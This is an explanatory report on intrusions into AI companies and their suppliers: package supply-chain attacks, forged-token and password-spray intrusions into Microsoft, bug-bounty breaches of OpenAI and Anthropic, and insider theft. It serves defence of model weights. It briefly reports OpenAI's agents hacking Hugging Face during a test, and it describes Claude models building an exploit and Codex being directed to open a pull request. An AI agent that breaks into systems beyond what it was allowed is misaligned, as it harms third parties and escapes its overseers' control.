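OpenAI's other mistake was not requiring new packages to reach a minimum age before installation. A one-day wait would have blocked the malicious versions of Axios and LiteLLM, but not those of XZ Utils, which went undetected for five weeks, or SolarWinds. Waiting therefore works better against attackers who are noticed quickly than against patient spies. It also delays urgent security fixes, so a company needs a way to make exceptions. OpenAI was introducing the wait when the May attack came, but the two infected devices did not have it yet.

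A **reproducible build** gives an identical file to anyone who compiles the same source code. Building Orion on a second, clean machine would have revealed the back door, because the two files would have differed. SolarWinds later adopted a version of this check, building its software in several separate environments and comparing the results. Repeating the XZ Utils build would have reproduced the back door, because the malicious script was in the release archive. Someone would have had to compare the archive with the public repository instead. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from Mozilla.ai, treats mismatches between a package and its repository as a warning sign. The March versions of LiteLLM had no matching release in the project's repository.

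**Isolated build machines.** A company can build each release on a fresh machine that has no connection to the office network and is deleted afterwards. The SolarWinds attackers would then have had to break in again for every build. Storing the signing key on a separate machine that installs no outside packages would have kept the Axios malware away from OpenAI's certificate. Isolation does not stop a malicious contributor like Jia Tan, whose code arrives through the normal process.

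A credential that expires within minutes is of little use to someone who steals it. If LiteLLM's build process had requested a new token for each release, the attackers who came in through Trivy would probably have had no valid token to use later. Short-lived credentials would have made less difference at SolarWinds, where the company itself published the compromised update.

### LiteLLM's second compromise

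LiteLLM adopted many of these measures after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists signed container images, releases from a private repository, and a publishing account tied to one laptop in the office. But LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that on 21 October 2026 the company's "own release pipeline built, signed and published" another malicious version. The company has not publicly identified the attacker.

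The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the company's investigation, which replaced an earlier and partly mistaken account. In May, staff accidentally published the master key to an experimental platform for AI agents. They noticed and flagged the mistake, but nobody revoked the key. On 10 October the attacker used it to enter the platform, where the agents submitted code changes with a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. That token gave the attacker control of every repository, which they used to steal two engineers' tokens.

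Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed its rule about the office laptop so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with the other. The malicious version was downloaded about 49,000 times in under two hours. A token limited to the agents' own tasks would have stopped the attack much earlier, and so would revoking the master key in May. Requiring two engineers for a release only helps if each has to prove they are present, for instance by touching a physical security key.

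## Two state intrusions into Microsoft, 2023 and 2024

The attacker who took over LiteLLM's repositories used a valid token. Two state-backed groups used the same kind of access against Microsoft, whose cloud services hold email and files for governments and companies. In 2023 a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 forged tokens that gave it access to mailboxes. Later that year Midnight Blizzard, the Russian group behind the SolarWinds hack, guessed a password and later read the email of Microsoft executives. Both groups abused the identity system, the part of a cloud service that checks who users are and what they may open. Anti-virus software looks for malicious programs, so it finds little in such attacks.

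Most of what is publicly known about Storm-0558 comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a panel of US officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents. For the review, it interviewed 20 organisations and had Microsoft's full cooperation, but many of the review's footnotes do not name the source.

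### What a signing key does

When an employee opens her email in a browser, the identity system checks her password and any second proof of identity. It then issues a token that identifies her and specifies what she may open, and signs it with a private signing key. The browser presents the token to the mail server. As Sophos explains, the mail server can check the signature on its own, so nobody has to maintain and share a list of genuine tokens.

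The mail server cannot distinguish a token issued by the identity system from one a thief has signed with the same key, so the thief can forge a token for any user the key covers. Passwords and second factors don't prevent this, because the identity system checks them before it issues a token, and the thief skips that step.

### From a consumer key to government mailboxes

Microsoft ran one identity system for consumers, such as Hotmail users, and another for organisations. Storm-0558 had a consumer key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and planned to retire in March 2021. Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped replacing them after the process led to a major outage. It had no alert to warn staff about ageing keys, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

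A consumer key should not have given access to a government mailbox. In 2018, Microsoft began publishing the details of its consumer and enterprise keys in one place, for applications that served both kinds of user. These applications had to check that a token's signature was genuine and that the key was the right kind for the account, but Microsoft's code library checked only the signature. When the mail system adopted the shared list in 2022, its developers assumed that the library did both checks, according to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023).

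Storm-0558 could therefore use the consumer key to sign a token for a government employee, and the mail server would accept it. The Board concluded that the group could get into essentially any account in the world on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

The group used this access sparingly. It read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Ambassador to China Nicholas Burns and Congressman Don Bacon. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. That access may have begun before 15 May, the start date Microsoft published, because Microsoft based the date on logs that went back only 30 days. Microsoft believes the group limited its targets to lower the risk of detection, much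 as the SolarWinds attackers had.

### How the State Department noticed

The State Department paid for a premium licence that included a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records access to mailboxes. Its security team had worked out which applications normally opened the department's mail and written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when access departed from that pattern. The team saw anomalies on 15 June 2023 and several alerts the next day. The rule had given false alarms before, and this activity could have been normal too, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft. They soon saw that the affected mailboxes belonged to people preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing.

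Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or infected someone's device. On Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices, which turned out to be irrelevant. On 26 June Microsoft discovered that its identity system had never issued the tokens. Almost immediately after Microsoft revoked the key, Storm-0558 began phishing for the same mailboxes, which suggests that it had lost its other way in. The revoked key also helped Microsoft find victims, because no legitimate system was using it, so any token it had signed was forged.

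Other victims could not investigate as the State Department had. The Commerce Department learned of the intrusion from Microsoft a week later and could not review what had happened, because Microsoft had not collected the detailed logs for customers without the premium licence. CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, simulated the attack and concluded that the intruders must have left entries in the MailItemsAccessed log.

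The licence only partly explains the State Department's success. The Board heard that few organisations analysed this log in any detail, which supports Stamos's argument after Aurora that logs are useless without staff to read them. The Board recommended that cloud providers give customers such logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months.

### The unexplained theft of the key

Nobody has established how or when Storm-0558 obtained the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole the key when it was created and that a quantum computer broke the encryption.

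In September 2023 Microsoft published what it called the most probable explanation. It said that a signing system had crashed in April 2021 and that the automatic snapshot of its memory, known as a crash dump, had accidentally included the key. Staff had moved the snapshot to a less protected network to study the crash, and Storm-0558 had taken it from there through an engineer's account. Microsoft soon realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct the statement until March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it. Microsoft still considers it most likely that the key escaped through an operational error and that the group found it through the engineer's account, but it has no logs that could confirm this.

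The evidence about the engineer's account is better. In 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a telecommunications software company. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised the device of an Affirmed engineer, who then received Microsoft credentials and connected the device to the corporate network. The group captured a token, used it to impersonate him, and in 2021 read documents about Microsoft's identity systems. No direct evidence connects this intrusion to the missing key. An AI developer that buys a smaller company could let in an intruder the same way.

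Storm-0558 may have been interested in login systems for a long time. According to the Board, Google's Threat Analysis Group linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Operation Aurora. Google said the Aurora group had looked for login source code, the engineers who wrote it, and where companies kept the relevant keys, which is consistent with the anonymous account of the theft of Google's Gaia code. The link is Google's own assessment, and the evidence for it is not public.

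### The Board's verdict

The Board found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. Microsoft could have stopped or limited the attack by replacing the old key, checking which accounts it covered, or looking for tokens that its own system had not issued. A customer, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The Board thought that any one of these failings might be understandable, but that together they showed Microsoft gave security too low a priority. It suggested that Microsoft consider delaying new cloud features until it had made substantial security improvements.

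The comparison with Microsoft's competitors is the most persuasive part of the review. Where possible, Google recorded tokens in a database when it issued them, so a forged token would have no matching record. Amazon gave each customer's users their own keys and made each signature valid for only one action. Oracle required a separate pair of keys for every customer. The Board relied on these companies' accounts of their own systems, which may be flattering. But each protection the Board recommended was in use at one or more major providers, so it is hard to argue that Microsoft could not have done better.

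### Midnight Blizzard's route to executives' email

Midnight Blizzard began its intrusion in late November 2023 with a password spray, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts. According to Microsoft (2024), the group made few attempts on a limited number of accounts to avoid a lockout. The group also sent its traffic through home internet connections, which made the logins look like those of ordinary users.

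The attackers guessed the password to an old account in a test tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud for trying things out. The account did not require a second factor. Microsoft said its current rules would have required one if the same team had set up the tenant in 2024, but nobody had updated the old system to meet those rules.

From this account the intruders took control of an old test application that still had high-level access to Microsoft's corporate environment. The application used OAuth, a standard that lets an application obtain data with its own token instead of a user's password. The intruders then created more OAuth applications and a new user account to approve them. They used the old application to give the new ones the "full_access_as_app" role, which allowed the intruders to read mailboxes. Closing the original test account might not have shut them out, because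 OAuth applications can keep their access after the account used to compromise them is closed.

Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after it began. The intruders had read what Microsoft (2024) called "a very small percentage" of its corporate email accounts, but these included accounts of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff. The company said at the time that it had no evidence that the intruders had accessed source code, customer systems or AI systems.

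Two months later, in March, Microsoft (2024) disclosed that the group had used information from the stolen emails to reach some source code repositories and internal systems. The emails also contained passwords or other secrets that customers had shared with Microsoft, and the group was trying to use them. Some of its activity, such as password spraying, had grown as much as tenfold in February. Microsoft still had no evidence that the group had compromised the systems that serve customers, but it did not repeat its earlier statement about AI systems.

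CISA's emergency directive *ED 24-02* (2024) confirmed that the group had also taken email between US federal agencies and Microsoft. iTnews' *Russian threat group crafted malicious OAuth apps to breach Microsoft* reported that Hewlett Packard Enterprise had disclosed a breach of its own cloud email.

### Why the intruders looked for information about themselves

According to Microsoft, the intruders initially searched the mailboxes for information about Midnight Blizzard itself. Microsoft didn't say why, but the group could have learned which of its servers and tools defenders recognised, so that it could replace those and keep using the rest. It could also have learned whether anyone had noticed the current intrusion.

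Midnight Blizzard had good reason to steal what Microsoft knew about it. Microsoft found the intrusion by combining its logs with what it called its "extensive knowledge of Midnight Blizzard". Exposure also seems to have hurt Storm-0558. Microsoft believes that an earlier disruption of that group's hidden network forced it to use simpler servers in 2023, which investigators could identify more easily.

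Security staff are therefore targets themselves. If they discuss an intrusion by email while the intruders can read their mailboxes, the intruders will know what the staff have found and plan to do next. Investigators need a separate way to communicate, set up before an attack. The same applies to AI developers that investigate state-backed misuse of their models, since a hacking group that read their files would learn how much the developer knows.

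### Model weights on rented machines

An AI developer that stores its weights in a rented cloud relies on the provider's identity system, which it usually cannot inspect, to decide who can read them. A thief who stole a signing key that covered the storage could create a token for the account that normally loads the model. He would get in even if the developer required every employee to use a physical security key, because he would never have to log in. Biometric Update, reporting on draft NIST guidance, explained that many traditional security controls stop being effective once an application accepts a valid token.

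The 2023 case does not show that Storm-0558 could have copied a model. Microsoft was confident that the group had used the key only for email, but the Board found that the key could also have opened other Microsoft and outside applications that trusted the same identity system. Because a stolen key's reach depends on the provider's design, a developer choosing a provider can ask whether each customer has separate keys, how often the provider replaces them, and whether a stolen token would work from another machine. According to the accounting firm KPMG, the NIST draft encourages organisations to clarify with their cloud providers who is responsible for such controls.

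A developer can also copy the State Department's method. Fewer people and programs need to read model weights than government email, so an unfamiliar reader should be easier to spot. This requires a log of every read, including reads by the provider's own staff. The method would work less well against an intruder who used a forged token to imitate the usual account at the usual time of day. Storm-0558 sometimes used servers near its targets, probably to make its activity look normal.

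Midnight Blizzard's method threatens AI developers even if their cloud provider never loses a key. Researchers often create test accounts and temporary applications and may forget to remove them when a project ends. An old application with permission to read the whole model store could give an intruder the weights without a further break-in. Developers also need to keep passwords and keys out of their emails to the cloud provider, because an intruder in the provider's mailboxes could use them.

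Renting machines from a large provider is not necessarily less safe for a young AI company than running its own. The company would otherwise need to build and monitor its own identity system, and few could do this as well as the provider. However, several developers may rent from the same provider, so one stolen key could put all of their models at risk.

### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme, in November 2023, the month Midnight Blizzard began its attack. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put the work so far at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. A Microsoft press release from February 2026 gave the equivalent of 35,000 engineers. Both figures measure labour, not the number of security specialists Microsoft hired.

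The company also appointed deputy chief information security officers to oversee security in particular parts of the business. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) announced three more such roles. One covers suppliers, another covers business operations, marketing and finance, and the third covers compliance with EU cybersecurity law.

In May 2024 Microsoft said part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress towards its security goals. Every employee also has a security priority tied to performance reviews, according to Cyber Security News' *Microsoft’s Secure Future Initiative*.

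Microsoft published its latest progress report in July 2026. In the summary, *Securing our future* (2026), the company said that 99.97% of its user-device combinations now had a phishing-resistant second login factor and that it had removed 1.4 million unused applications. Both measures address weaknesses that Midnight Blizzard exploited, though the group needed only one unprotected account, and the remaining 0.03% may include quite a few at a company this large. Microsoft had also blocked 83% of its software build pipelines from downloading packages from unapproved sources, which should reduce the risk of attacks like the one on Axios.

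Across the whole initiative, three objectives had reached their target by July 2026, three were close and twelve had made significant progress, according to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026). The November report listed 28 objectives, so if that number has not changed, the other ten are further behind.

All of these figures come from Microsoft, and no independent audit of the initiative appears to be public. Rob Joyce, the former head of the NSA's hacking unit, who served on the Cyber Safety Review Board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had seen significant effort by Microsoft to replace outdated technology and improve its basic security. The technology journalist Paul Thurrott was more sceptical. In *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, he rejected the company's claim to the largest cybersecurity engineering effort in history, because Microsoft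 had not halted development of its main software as it had for a security programme 22 years earlier. He still thought the company seemed sincere about improving.

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that CISA check every year which protections the major cloud providers had in place, publish the results, and name any company that refused to answer.

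## Intrusions into OpenAI and Anthropic, 2023 to 2026

No government body appears to have reviewed an intrusion into OpenAI or Anthropic as thoroughly as the Cyber Safety Review Board reviewed the Microsoft intrusion. Most of what the public knows comes from the two companies, the people who broke in, and unnamed employees who spoke to journalists. Apart from the malicious software packages of 2026, four cases are public in some detail. A hacker read OpenAI's internal chat in 2023, and a group called SweetSpecter sent malicious emails to OpenAI's staff in 2024. In 2026, the security company Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI, another security company, Cathedral Systems, broke into Anthropic, and both reported what they had found.

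Only SweetSpecter has suspected links to a state, and OpenAI says the group's emails were blocked. So none of the four cases shows that a state-backed group got inside either company, though RAND's experts thought most such attacks stay secret.

A hacker also claimed to have stolen more than 20 million OpenAI logins, but the security firm KELA found that they came from password-stealing malware, not from OpenAI's systems, Firstpost reported.

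### The 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal chat

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024 in an article that The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The article's two unnamed sources said the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its AI. It is not publicly known how the hacker got in or how OpenAI noticed.

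OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, according to SC Media. They did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They also did not tell the FBI. Hollingworth (2024) added in *2023 OpenAI hack revealed* that one employee had warned that future incidents could seriously affect national security.

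The executives may have been right about the hacker, but their evidence is not public. The FBI might have had intelligence about the hacker that OpenAI lacked, so the company gave up its best chance to check its conclusion when it kept the breach to itself.

A November 2026 Reuters report, carried by The Indian Express, said the stolen details concerned GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI replied that the hacker had accessed only channels open to the whole company on Slack, a workplace chat service. If so, any employee's account would have been enough.

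### SweetSpecter's emails to OpenAI staff

In May 2024, a source that OpenAI considered credible told the company that a group known as SweetSpecter was spear-phishing some of its employees at their work and personal addresses. OpenAI disclosed this on 9 October 2024 (Fiegerman, 2024, *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*).

According to OpenAI's case study *SweetSpecter* (2024), the sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed technical support and attached an archive called "some problems.zip", which contained a Windows shortcut file. An employee who opened the shortcut would have seen a document listing ChatGPT error messages, like one a real customer might send. In the background, the shortcut would have decrypted and started SugarGh0st, a remote-access Trojan that lets its operator run commands, take screenshots and copy data from the machine.

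OpenAI's security team contacted the employees it thought the group had targeted and found that existing controls had kept the emails out of their corporate accounts. The company said the attempts failed, but it did not report separately on the employees' personal accounts, which its filters would not normally cover. An employee who reads personal email on a work laptop could let an intruder in.

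OpenAI examined the servers behind the campaign, found ChatGPT accounts using the same infrastructure, and banned them. The users had asked about known software flaws, ways into a car manufacturer's systems, and attachment names that would get past email filters. OpenAI concluded that the answers had given them no abilities beyond what public sources offered. Because the attackers had used ChatGPT, OpenAI also had a record of what they were working on.

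OpenAI called SweetSpecter a "suspected China-based adversary", which gives the group's probable location but leaves open whether it works for the government. It said that the group had emerged in 2023, that its known targets had been political organisations in the Middle East, Africa and Asia, and that nobody had publicly reported it attacking an American AI company before. FortiGuard's *Sweet Specter*, an entry in a security vendor's threat catalogue, goes further in its assessment, citing alleged ties to the Chinese state, believed links to three other groups, and a goal of corporate espionage. OpenAI relied on a source it did not name to attribute the ChatGPT accounts, although it credited the security company Proofpoint for a picture of one of the emails.

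### Hacktron's route into OpenAI's code

The next publicly known intrusion was a test by three researchers at Hacktron AI, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, who took over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts on 25 July 2026. They were taking part in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find and report security flaws. They described the intrusion in *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), a post on Hacktron's website dated 13 September.

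The researchers started with OpenAI's public discussion forum, which runs on Discourse and lets users upload pictures. The forum's server used the open-source software libheif to read a common phone picture format. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, examine the installed version. Claude found that it lacked several security fixes that libheif's developers had already made, according to C5N's *Hackearon cuentas de OpenAI con ayuda de Claude*. The software came from Debian, a version of Linux, whose developers had not added the necessary fix to their own copy.

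The unfixed flaw was a heap overflow. A program that opens a picture reserves a block of memory for it, and a specially made file can make the program write past the end of that block. If the attacker controls what gets overwritten, the server can run the attacker's instructions. Opus 4.8 failed to produce a working attack, but a newer model, Opus 5, succeeded, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*. The researchers had permission to use a version of Claude with fewer restrictions on security work. They uploaded the model's picture as a profile photo and did the remaining steps by hand.

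People could log in to the public forum with their OpenAI accounts, and each login created a token. The forum needed the token only to confirm who the user was, but OpenAI's identity system had also given the token access to the user's ChatGPT account and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Because the researchers controlled the forum, they could collect tokens on its server and use them to enter the accounts of employees who had logged in.

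One employee had connected Codex to the company's account on GitHub, a service that stores code. The researchers told Codex to open a pull request, a proposal to change code, in OpenAI's main internal repository. They chose this because it would prove they had access without requiring them to read anything sensitive.

Hacktron said that it then stopped without examining the source code. C5N reported that OpenAI's later review found limited reads of metadata and commits (records of changes to the code). Both accounts may be true, because opening a pull request can involve some such reads. Tom's Hardware wrote that the employee's account was also linked to Slack and email. Hacktron claimed only that it could "potentially" have reached other connected services, which is the safer claim to rely on.

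OpenAI fixed its login system about 14 hours after receiving the report, cancelled the affected sessions and paid a $6,500 reward. The company said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI had noticed the intrusion before Hacktron reported it.

Storm-0558 had to forge its tokens, whereas Hacktron used genuine ones that gave too much access. Limiting each token to the service that requested it would have confined Hacktron to the forum. Denying coding agents access to the main repository would have protected the code even after Hacktron had compromised the accounts.

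### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic

Cathedral Systems is a security start-up founded in 2026 by former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a defunct US government cost-cutting body. In early October 2026 it told Anthropic that it had entered the company's internal systems through Anthropic's bug bounty programme. The Washington Post made the case public later that month, after its journalists saw a draft of Cathedral's report.

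UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* reported that Cathedral's researchers first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. They then turned to software that Anthropic bought from other companies for sales and administrative work. By Cathedral's account, its AI agents needed less than 12 hours, not counting the earlier days of failed attempts, to find routes to meeting transcripts, salary data, job offers, and Slack messages in which employees discussed advanced models. Neither Cathedral nor Anthropic has named the software, for security reasons.

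Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but described it more narrowly. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, the company said Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details for some customers and partners and basic user account records. It said Cathedral had not reached source code or model weights. Inc. Russia's fuller summary of the Post's article added that customers' messages and the models' answers were also out of reach. Anthropic's quoted statements do not directly address the Slack messages, so the claim about them rests on Cathedral's report.

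The two companies also disagree about how Cathedral behaved. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems, and of exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic had cut off access the same day. Anthropic switched off the affected services until their suppliers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws, and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

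Both sides have an interest in how the story is told. Cathedral sells cybersecurity services and has contracts with three federal agencies, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, who investigated Operation Aurora and is now security chief of the AI company Cognition, offers a useful third view because he reviewed Cathedral's findings. He called the discovery serious and said connecting outside applications to company systems remained a pressing problem for the whole industry. He also thought Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

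An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration told the Post that if such a young company could get in, Chinese hackers might soon do so too. That is plausible for the systems Cathedral reached. The intrusions are weaker evidence that hackers could reach the weights, which neither Cathedral's agents nor Hacktron's researchers are known to have approached. But both companies stopped early, whereas a state group would have kept its access and looked for a way further in.

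### What code and chat give away without the weights

OpenAI keeps most of its code in a single repository, or monorepo. The programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog an account of the company's engineering that described the monorepo as "giant" and mostly written in Python. Its contents ranged from libraries by veteran Google engineers to throwaway notebooks by new PhDs. Researchers run small experiments in notebooks, so a rival who reads them can learn what OpenAI has tried as well as what it sells.

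OpenAI says the monorepo holds only part of its code and contains neither the weights nor critical details of its models. The company keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. But people familiar with the company told Reuters that anyone who could open the code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The same was true of Google's code at the time of Aurora. The monorepo's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but an AI agent can now search that much material for them.

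Code can also help an intruder reach the weights. Scripts that deploy a model may name the storage where its files are kept and the accounts allowed to read them. Repositories sometimes hold credentials too, as some of OpenAI's did in May 2026.

An intruder who can change the code could also plant a back door. Hacktron's pull request was only a proposal, which another engineer would normally have to approve. It was number 1186742 in the sequence GitHub uses for both pull requests and reported problems, so more than a million items had probably come before it, many presumably automatic. A small malicious change might go unnoticed among them. It is also unclear whether Hacktron could have approved the request from a second employee's account, as LiteLLM's attacker did with a second stolen token.

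Chat systems hold information that may never appear in code. Researchers use them to explain why a method worked, which experiments failed and what they plan to try next. The 2023 hacker obtained details of GPT-4 from such discussions. An intruder can also learn who maintains which system and write that person a convincing message. Employees sometimes paste passwords into conversations, and an intruder could use these the way Midnight Blizzard used the secrets in Microsoft's emails. The salary data and job offers that Cathedral reached could help an intelligence service choose an employee to recruit.

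Either kind of system is hard to lock down without slowing the work. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had tried to keep an open research culture, partly to attract staff and partly because free discussion can lead to breakthroughs. Some of their employees think this openness has gone too far. RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин* reports that a developer who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 had criticised the company for discussing critical work on ordinary chat services such as Slack.

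### What OpenAI's staff warned about

Reuters published its report in November 2026, a month after prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in a conference room. Five people familiar with the company said that some employees had raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. These employees thought the controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

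The best-known warning came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", which argued that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared it with some board members later that year, after the breach of the chat system. Three people described the memo to Reuters. The title was provocative, and neither the 2023 breach nor any other public case shows that China had obtained OpenAI's research. There is better evidence for the more modest point that a capable intruder could easily access a great deal, since Hacktron needed only one employee's account to get into the monorepo.

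Employees also worried that OpenAI kept many of its research documents on GitHub and Slack. OpenAI and one of the five sources said the company had since restricted access to sensitive work. Three people said that employees often modified internal tools, such as the sandboxes (isolated environments) in which researchers test new models, and that OpenAI did not always check the changes for security flaws. Sandboxes became a more urgent concern in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

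Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, blamed competition. He wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even when the threat came from the country's greatest adversaries. Most of the other complaints come from people Reuters did not name, so readers cannot tell how many of them worked on security or still had access to OpenAI's systems in 2026.

OpenAI disputed that it had neglected the problem. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said the company was one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invested heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. She said its recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job". The company said it now reviewed its internal tools regularly, and it pointed to the work of Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer since October 2024. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI had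 begun to change its approach, and one said it had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced that it planned another "internal security sprint".

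## Employees who take or pass on secrets: Google, OpenAI and North Korean remote workers

Hacktron and Cathedral had to find a way into OpenAI and Anthropic, but an insider already has a badge, a laptop and an account from the employer. Some insiders decide on their own to profit from that access. An outside party, such as a foreign government, recruits others after they join. A government can also have its own people apply for jobs under false names. The court's findings suggest that Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, acted for himself. Prosecutors have hinted that an OpenAI engineer was recruited but have not included that in the charges. North Korea places its workers in companies on a large scale.

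### Linwei Ding's year of copying

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the systems that train and run its large AI models. He began uploading confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The first indictment, in March 2024, alleged that he uploaded more than 500 files, and a second in 2025 raised the number to more than 1,000.

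At trial, prosecutors presented evidence that Ding had taken over 2,000 pages. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists their subjects: Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Ding therefore took designs for the hardware and software that produce model weights, but not the weights themselves. The material was closer to algorithmic insights, and far smaller than a model.

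According to the indictment, Ding copied text from Google's documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Prosecutors said this helped him avoid immediate detection, probably because the PDFs were new files that a tool monitoring the originals would not flag.

In June 2022, a month after the first upload, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, Rongshu. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company in China, Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about either. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document on Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". While Ding was in China promoting the company, an intern used Ding's Google badge several times to make it seem that he was in the office.

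The indictment also describes how Google caught him. In early December 2023 Google noticed that he had uploaded more files while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the material. He then downloaded the earlier files to his own computer and resigned. A few days later Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It locked his laptop, searched its logs of his network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The logs went back about 19 months, and a company that kept them for the usual 90 days would have found only the last few files.

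### Why the espionage convictions fell

Under US law, a person who steals a file can be charged with theft of trade secrets, economic espionage or both. Theft of trade secrets carries up to 10 years in prison per count, and requires that the thief intended to benefit someone other than the owner and knew that the theft would harm the owner. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years per count, and prosecutors must prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected Ding's argument that the offence also required state sponsorship, Courthouse News reported.

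Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets and that breaking an employer's rules was not a crime. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Judge Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August but left the theft convictions in place.

Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding had the Chinese government in mind when he copied the documents at issue, between May 2022 and April 2023. Ding did not apply to a Chinese government talent programme in Shanghai until late 2023, when he wrote that he would help China reach international standards in computing power. In the order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria added that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government. He had earlier found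 overwhelming evidence that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. Since the acquittal, the Justice Department's January statement that Ding stole "on behalf of China's government" is out of date.

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, which he considered too low for a "systematic, brazen" theft. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. Ding is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

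### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day. He has pleaded not guilty and has not been tried.

The complaint, summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), alleges that Alfozan wrapped the recorder in toilet paper and plugged it into the television's USB port on about 28 September. Executives used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with governments. Alfozan had no authority to attend those discussions, but cameras showed him near the room on several dates. On 5 October he allegedly went in and looked behind the television. The Korea Times'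 *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that, the same day, security staff opened a bag he had left unattended and found a similar recorder with his wallet and identification.

OpenAI said it had used its own models to work out what the recorder was and who had planted it. According to its statement in the Hindustan Times, the company had no indication "at this time" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

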